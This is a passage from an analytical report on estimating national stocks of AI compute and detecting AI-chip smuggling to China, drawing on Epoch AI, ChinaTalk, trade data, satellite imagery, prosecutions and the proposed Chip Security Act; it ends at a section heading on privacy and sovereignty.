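Analysts have had one chance to check this method against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model had produced estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These errors are small for a method that relies on press reports of prices, but Nvidia is the easiest company to study. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI has to infer its spending from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, then estimate the price from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin.

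Adding up the leading designers' chips gives a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), the Epoch AI figure that ChinaTalk used in spring 2026. Much of this stock is new. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the number of GB200 and GB300 chips at 3.4 million at the end of 2025. These Blackwell models had been on sale for about a year and already supplied roughly 40% of the world's peak computing power.

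An estimate of any country's compute is of little use without a date, because the world's stock of compute is growing so quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the whole stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 Epoch AI measured new sales instead, and found that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100e, a tenth of that 20 million. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the most recent year Epoch AI measured, it will pass 50 million H100e by the end of December.

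The world total also has gaps. It starts in 2022, leaves out smaller designers, and counts chips when companies deliver them, which can be some time before a data centre switches them on.

### Working up from wafers, packaging and memory

Analysts can also estimate the number of chips from manufacturing data. Each type of chip takes up a known area of a silicon wafer and needs a known amount of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Someone who knew how many wafers TSMC had processed for Nvidia could work out the maximum number of chips Nvidia could have received.

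The main weakness in estimates of chip production is yield, the share of dies that work, which manufacturers guard closely. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 dies the size of an H100's, so it gives 30 chips if half work and 48 if 80% work. Stockpiles add to the error, because a company may buy memory in one year and use it in the next.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* uses component counts mainly to check its sales estimates. These counts also help officials decide whether to license H200 sales to China. The exporter has to show that the sale will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, and an official can test that only by converting chips into wafers, packaging and memory.

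Production estimates matter most for Huawei, whose chip sales are much harder to find in company accounts than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or 1.31 million in total. It also reports poor yields at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes the chips. ChinaTalk gives a total of 1.25 million, which it took from Epoch AI. Both totals may rest on the same estimate, because Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from the estimates of outside analysts, and SemiAnalysis is one of the best known.

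### Adding up customs records

Sales figures rarely show where a chip ended up, so Epoch AI adds each country's recorded imports to its domestic production. The results, published in October 2026, show that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 through 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker.

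Customs officers record goods under international codes, which have no separate category for AI chips. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, from the Federal Reserve, uses three codes for AI hardware. Those codes also cover ordinary servers and computer parts, and some AI hardware is recorded under other codes, so the totals can be too high or too low.

Two governments can also classify the same goods under different trade codes. In July 2025 the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under one of the three codes, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports to the United States. Under another code, the United States recorded $1 billion and Taiwan $4.6 billion. Their totals across all three codes were close, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion, but an analyst who had followed a single code would have been wrong by billions of dollars. Even the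 totals do not always match. In April 2024 the United States recorded $3.7 billion and Taiwan $5.9 billion.

Chips inside finished products are even harder to trace. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States reported importing only $40 billion worth of chips in 2023, when world exports were around $800 billion. That figure is low for a country that uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds and makes about a tenth, because many chips enter the country inside servers, phones and cars, which have their own trade codes. United Nations data also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that passes from one to the other counts as an export a second time.

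Disagreements between countries' trade records can be a sign of chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China had recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia had recorded sending.

An older method lists known computing clusters instead of using customs data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%. The American share is close to the one from trade data, but this may be a coincidence, because companies choose which clusters to announce and the Federal Reserve estimates that such lists cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve also treats the Chinese entries as a minimum.

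### Satellite images and the Horinger study

Unlike trade data, satellite images can show whether a country's chips sit in one large site or many small ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) demonstrates this with Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia.

They first had to find out which buildings were running. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's ongoing record of the site, relies on water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and the coloured streaks that spinning cooling fans leave in satellite images. The streaks appear because satellite cameras often record each colour at a slightly different instant. The first building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August.

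The researchers then estimated how much electricity the computers could draw by counting and measuring the cooling units and calculating how much heat these could remove. They arrived at 170 megawatts for the three running buildings and up to 286 megawatts once a fourth opens. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they compared this with the capacity of the site's electrical substation, 304 megawatts, and of its backup generators, 230 megawatts.

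The last step, estimating the number of chips from the site's power, is the least certain because the roof hides the chips. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, to infer that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal roughly 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumed that 76% of the racks were occupied, which is the rate reported for the whole Horinger development zone, including other companies' data centres.

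The main finding is that the site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and even large errors in these assumptions would change that share little. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, or 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to raise the site's total to 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and a later one to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028, while Colossus 2 also grows.

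Another AI campus in Inner Mongolia is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts it at 123,000 H100e, around 11% of Colossus 2. It lists ByteDance as only "possibly" the owner and user of the chips, and satellite images don't show who a site's tenants are.

China looks much stronger when measured by electrical capacity alone. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts expected in the United States by the end of 2026. China's capacity is therefore more than 40% of the American figure, although it has only about a seventh as much AI compute by the customs count. Many of these data centres do ordinary computing, and Chinese AI chips do less work per watt. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed 15-fold, which suggests that some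 analysts were counting different kinds of building.

### From owners to users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This estimate also relies on inference. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers together provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each customer's share.

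Epoch AI checks the analysts' figures against each company's capital spending. The analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget even though Meta was spending heavily on AI that year. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. For China, it counts the chips that mainland customers bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, plus Huawei's. The count leaves out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

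OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important AI developers, own very few chips and rent the rest, so a list of owners would almost miss them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100e (90% range: 1.3 to 2.2 million), Google DeepMind 1.6 million (1 to 2.5 million) and Anthropic 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). DeepMind's range is the widest because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

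OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in power. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The ratio of chips to power changes as hardware improves. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI had about 500 H100 equivalents per megawatt in 2023 and 900 in 2025. Huawei's Horinger site has about 480, so an analyst who applied OpenAI's 2025 ratio to it would estimate nearly twice its true compute.

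### Two estimates of China's compute

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute available to China, by authors who shared their work with each other only after both had finished. Aqib Zakaria estimated supply, in H100e, as follows.

| Source of compute | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
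| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the world's 20 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's figure of about 10%, but a quarter to a half of ChinaTalk's total may be outside China. Without the rented chips, the count falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's trade data and ChinaTalk's first three rows both measure where chips are located, and they roughly agree.

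Nick Corvino's companion article in ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much compute China would need for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses. The total was the equivalent of 237,000 H100 chips running day and night. Chips that serve users are often idle, so Corvino divided by 55% to get 431,000.

Corvino based his estimate for training on the chip-hours that DeepSeek had disclosed for its V3 model, which he raised by half because he suspected that Chinese laboratories under-report. He then estimated how many runs each laboratory makes in a year, which gave a total of 298 million chip-hours a year, or 128,000 H100e if each chip is available for about 2,336 hours. Training and inference together need at least 558,000 H100e. He assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any given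 moment, which implies a stock of 2.8 million H100e.

The result closely matches Zakaria's estimate, which Corvino gives as 2.7 million, but the match is weak evidence. The 20% comes from conversations and the range that other people commonly propose. The answer would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Two ranges this wide would overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

Corvino's last step also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run, and he then divides by a utilisation rate that allows for idle chips again. About 271,000 chips are busy at an average moment, with 237,000 serving users and 34,000 training models if the 298 million chip-hours are spread over the whole year. Dividing 271,000 by the 20% utilisation rate gives 1.4 million H100e, half his published figure.

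The supply count is also fragile. A single news story about a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised its median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000. Zakaria says he would be shocked if the total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

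#### China's official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own figures for the country's AI compute. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported an official figure of 1,882 exaflops.

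These figures are not directly comparable with 2.8 million H100e because the work in one operation depends on the precision of the numbers. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers but only about 1,000 trillion on 16-bit ones. So 1,882 exaflops equals about 940,000 H100s if officials counted 8-bit operations, or 1.9 million if they counted 16-bit ones, as is usual in Chinese statistics.

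The official figure also appears to cover only capacity inside China, while more than a third of ChinaTalk's total is abroad. At 16-bit precision, Zakaria's 1.8 million H100e inside China would be about 1,800 exaflops, between the two official numbers. This rough agreement is encouraging, but the definitions may still differ. The government may have counted older chips that Zakaria left out, and owners of smuggled Nvidia hardware may not have declared it.

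### Chips rented from abroad

Remote access is the largest part of ChinaTalk's supply count, and the least certain because it leaves little public evidence. The chips enter Malaysia or Indonesia legally, and the Chinese tenant sends only data. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. Zakaria therefore combined confirmed clusters with guesses about reported ones, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones.

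Outside analysts have to infer who rents data centers from partial evidence. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance. It calculates that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are likely Chinese, added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026. Even if ChinaTalk is right about ByteDance, analysts can't work out the company's share of the chips from its share of DayOne's revenue.

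By November, a new ChinaTalk model put rented chips at a fifth of China's compute, down from over a third in April. ChinaTalk now estimates that Chinese firms rent roughly 1.2 million H100e in clusters large enough for frontier work. If that is about a fifth of the total, China has access to around 6 million H100e, twice the April estimate, so the lower share does not mean that Chinese firms were renting less. Some of the increase in the total is real growth and some comes from the new method, but the published figures do not separate the two.

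ChinaTalk also changed its view on whether Chinese firms could use rented chips for large training runs. In April it doubted they could, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that distance should not hinder training much, which seems right because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. In November ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as a third of the compute on which China could train its most advanced models.

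### Where peak operations mislead

All these totals add up chips by peak arithmetic speed, which is a weakness because arithmetic speed isn't always what limits performance. It is usually the limit while a model processes a user's question. But generating the answer requires fetching the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so the limit is then often memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

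China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which Zakaria counts as 224,000 H100e. But an H20 can move 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.35 for an H100, so by memory bandwidth the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many. An official who looked only at H100e would have thought the H20 a minor concession, though it was arguably better than the H100 for serving users.

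Huawei's gap with Nvidia also narrows when chips are compared by memory bandwidth instead of peak operations. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, one Nvidia Blackwell B200 equals more than three Huawei Ascend 910Cs by peak operations but slightly less than two by memory bandwidth.

Memory alone is not enough to compare chips either, because large models run across many chips that have to exchange data. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* tested two Nvidia systems on a DeepSeek model. Judging by the specifications, the newer system would do at most 25% more work per dollar. At best it did 131% more, because its larger memory let engineers divide the model between chips in a way that would not fit on the older system.

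Epoch AI created the Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026, to capture these limits, and used it to calculate the 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference. The index depends on an assumed typical workload, so it is a narrower measure than H100e. For export controls, officials probably need peak operations to judge how fast a buyer could train a model, and the index to judge how many users or agents the buyer could serve.

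### What a government could add

BIS has records that would settle some of these questions. In November 2026 the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as many chips as in China's entire rented pool. BIS had returned the applications without acting on them. Officials could see from the applications who wanted the chips, how many and where, while outside analysts were still piecing together the same plans from leases and building permits. BIS would still need delivery records to know what the buyers received, because applications only show what they wanted.

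Company reports could replace the weakest assumptions behind chip counts. Nvidia's sales ledger would show prices that now have to be guessed, and cloud companies' customer records would show who rents the chips. The November 2026 rule requires customer checks and shipment reports that provide some of this information.

Intelligence agencies could improve the satellite work. Epoch AI based its Horinger timeline on seven high-resolution images taken over almost three years, so its opening dates for buildings can be off by months. An agency could photograph the site far more often, and infrared images could show how much heat the buildings give off at night. An intercepted purchase order might identify the chips inside, which the images would not.

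Even with all these records, a government would miss some chip use. The November rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. According to ChinaTalk, it would therefore not apply to a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia.

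## Estimating and detecting smuggled chips

Nvidia's accounts record a smuggled chip as an ordinary sale to its first buyer. Epoch AI's count of chip owners excludes smuggled chips, and the high end of ChinaTalk's estimate of them is seven times the low end. Improving on these figures requires first understanding how the chips get to China.

### From a legal sale to a Chinese buyer

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A server maker sells machines containing Nvidia chips to a distributor or cloud company in a country where the chips can legally be sent. The buyer, which may be a shell company that does little real business, passes the servers to a broker, who repacks and mislabels them and ships them to Hong Kong or mainland China. Dealers there can sell them fairly openly, because reselling the chips is not a crime in China.

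The best-documented case involves a US server maker widely believed to be Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company order servers under the pretense that the company would use them itself. The servers allegedly went through Taiwan to the company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

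Prosecutors also allege that the defendants fooled inspectors by filling a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers while the real ones were already in China. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas before a Commerce Department inspection.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro itself is not a defendant, according to Mint's *What to know about Super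 Micro Computer* (2026).

The value of the servers that reached China is also unsettled. The often-quoted $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have given a value for only one batch that reached China, at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in spring 2025.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a less clear case. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or may have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's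 chief executive, says his company studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", but that count would not include any chips that Megaspeed never deployed.

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, but has not disclosed any charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* and later reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Having Chinese customers would not prove smuggling, because a cloud company could rent chips to them without moving the hardware, which US rules seemed to allow until November 2026.

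Evidence that chips reached China can be much firmer than evidence about who sent them. In November 2026, Bloomberg found that a Chinese company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts that reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Taiwan's Gigabyte had made it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that such racks, which can weigh over 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

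Gigabyte then traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025, but said it did not know how the rack got to Shanghai, according to CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*. The data centre has ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and the borrower has worked for Megaspeed. But International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack.

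Smaller smuggling routes can be detected too. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts. These sums are far smaller than those in the Supermicro case, mainly because C4ADS could count only chips named in documents.

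### Epoch AI's two counts

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of AI chips smuggled into China by counting the same chips in two places. The diversion count covers chips leaving legal sales channels outside China, and the resale count covers chips on the market inside it. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both places, so the two counts should roughly agree.

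For the diversion count, Epoch AI listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, almost nine-tenths of the total between them. Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations are false or exaggerated, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has reported. Its middle assumptions are that the reports are 80% accurate and that they cover 25% of all smuggling. A simple version of the calculation is

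282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

The answer depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light.

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled compute, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

The assumed accuracy of the reports affects the estimate far less. Varying it across Epoch AI's 90% range, from 61% to 94%, moves the estimate only between about 690,000 and 1.06 million.

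The detection rate is also the number with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. But investigations take time, so much of the smuggling from 2025 may not have been detected when Epoch AI published in April 2026. The report gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note, a discrepancy that affects only the low end of the estimate of smuggled chips.

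Epoch AI's median for the diversion count is about 530,000 H100e, well below 900,000, because Epoch discounts the two largest cases individually. It assumes that China received between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the midpoints of both ranges reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e, and the same calculation then gives about 610,000. The remaining difference between 610,000 and 530,000 probably comes from the shape of the ranges. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the calculation would give about 430,000.

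For the resale count, Epoch AI used a method from the think tank CNAS, multiplying the number of sellers in China by the chips each one handles. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100, though their reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

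Volumes per seller are very uncertain because a few big dealers can sell more than all the others combined. Between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking H20 sales, one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. Epoch AI allowed for much larger sellers in those months. Its median estimate for resale through 2025 is about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

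Epoch AI handled these ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The spread of the totals gives the 90% interval. Epoch AI then averaged the diversion and resale results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

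That interval may be too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent, and these two rely partly on the same journalism. Five of the smaller cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists. Reporters who studied the Chinese market in 2025 also repeatedly came across Supermicro servers, some of which may be the ones in the indictment.

The low end of the interval would mean that the authorities and journalists have already found most of the smuggling, while the high end would mean that smugglers have supplied more than half of the AI compute in China.

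#### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It stressed that it was extrapolating from known cases and that the figure was not a count of confirmed ones. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for its 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's comparison uses these medians:

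| Year | Other source | Other source, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Other source, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates are about a quarter higher in number of chips but more than half higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because it assumes that the smuggled chips were more powerful. It estimates that Blackwells made up roughly half of the 2025 total, citing the Supermicro indictment and reports that Chinese dealers had them readily available.

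The three estimates are close given how wide their ranges are, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate and the resale half of Epoch AI's model both build on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates contain some of the same error.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

Analysts can look for smuggling without relying on journalists by comparing one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports, known as mirror data. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling could produce this gap, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials but has much less reason to hide the servers from Chinese ones.

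The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and if importers declared those prices, it would buy only 90,000 to 120,000. Even if the whole difference is smuggling, it explains at most about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The rest would have had to come by other routes or under other customs codes.

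There are several innocent explanations for such a difference:

- China generally attributes an import to the country that made it, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a trader in Singapore who sends it on to China, China records an import from Malaysia but Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports at all.
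- Two customs services may put the same server under different codes, as the United States and Taiwan did with billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware.
- Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries do not, although this normally adds only a few per cent.

Analysts can test whether record-keeping or smuggling explains the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures. If other electronics show the same gap, the cause is probably record-keeping. Smuggling is more likely if the gap opened when the United States tightened its export controls and the goods' value per kilogram matches that of AI servers.

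Mirror data can also miss smuggling altogether. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport. According to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), the shipper had declared them as electric components. If the receiving country had recorded them under the same description, a comparison of server statistics would not have revealed the shipment.

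### Inspections, resale notices and informants

BIS's traditional tool is the end-use check, in which an officer visits a buyer to confirm that it still has the goods and uses them as promised. BIS usually needs the host government's cooperation. Axelrod (2023), then head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that a foreign government has 60 days to enable a check. If the government does not, BIS may put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with that buyer harder. Continued delay can put the buyer on the Entity List, the trade blacklist. Buyers therefore have a reason to press their governments to let inspectors in.

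The dummy servers show that an inspector who looks only at boxes and stickers can miss diverted chips. A better check is to choose chips from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers and require the buyer to switch them on. The inspector can test a random sample instead of the whole stock. If a company has diverted a tenth of a large stock, a sample of 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing (1 − 0.9^30).

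BIS can catch more smugglers by visiting suspicious buyers, but those visits don't show how common smuggling is among other buyers. If BIS also visited a few hundred buyers at random, the share with missing chips would be direct evidence of the diversion rate, which Epoch AI now infers partly from tax evasion. The random visits would take staff time that BIS might prefer to spend on suspects.

Compulsory resale notices would address the problem Gigabyte had in Malaysia. Gigabyte knew its own customer and held written promises against diversion, but did not know where the rack went next. If each owner had to notify BIS or the manufacturer before selling or moving a chip, there would be a record of every lawful owner. Smugglers would not file notices, but when a chip turned up in Shanghai, investigators could start with its last registered owner, who would have to explain why there was no notice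 of a sale.

Congress has considered part of this. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require the commerce secretary to write rules within a year on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of end user, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chipmakers would have to share credible information about possible diversion. That duty is weaker than requiring every owner to report every sale, because it covers only what a company happens to learn.

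Smuggling schemes that use brokers, warehouse workers and forged papers involve many people, so informants can reveal what an inspector would miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Large rewards would probably also attract many weak tips, which BIS staff would have to sort through.

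### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Location verification would let officials check where chips are without visiting them. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

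A quick reply proves that a chip is nearby, because a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since a smuggler can delay it to make the chip seem farther away, or the connection may just be bad. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in storage, under repair or in China. If 1% of a million tracked chips were offline on a given day for ordinary reasons, officials would have to account for 10,000 chips. They would need a rule for how long a chip may stay offline before someone has to show it to them.

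Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. According to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), the tool covers 100,000 GPUs and Nvidia gave no start date. That is a small number of GPUs for a company that sells millions a year. The same article cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as putting the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai but not two neighbouring data centres in Johor.

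Customers install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software themselves, so a shell company that plans to send its servers to China can choose not to install it. Nvidia would have to treat missing data as a reason to stop selling to that customer, and by then the first shipment might already have left for China.

The Chip Security Act, part of the annual defence bill that Congress has yet to pass, would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026.

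Even if the bill passes, it may not lead to automatic location checks. The March version accepted several security mechanisms, including regular audits, and gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the Supermicro case supports the point, since the defendants allegedly prepared their dummies before an inspection. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits.

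#### Objections from chipmakers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later is better evidence that basic tracking is feasible, but it does not show that the tracking would withstand a customer trying to defeat it.

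Chipmakers could also lose customers who don't want American tracking in their data centres. For now, few of these customers have a good alternative, because Huawei produces far less compute than Nvidia. The objection would be stronger if Chinese chips improved and their makers could export them in large numbers. The March version of the bill let the commerce secretary waive some requirements that would hurt American competitiveness.

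#### Privacy and sovereignty

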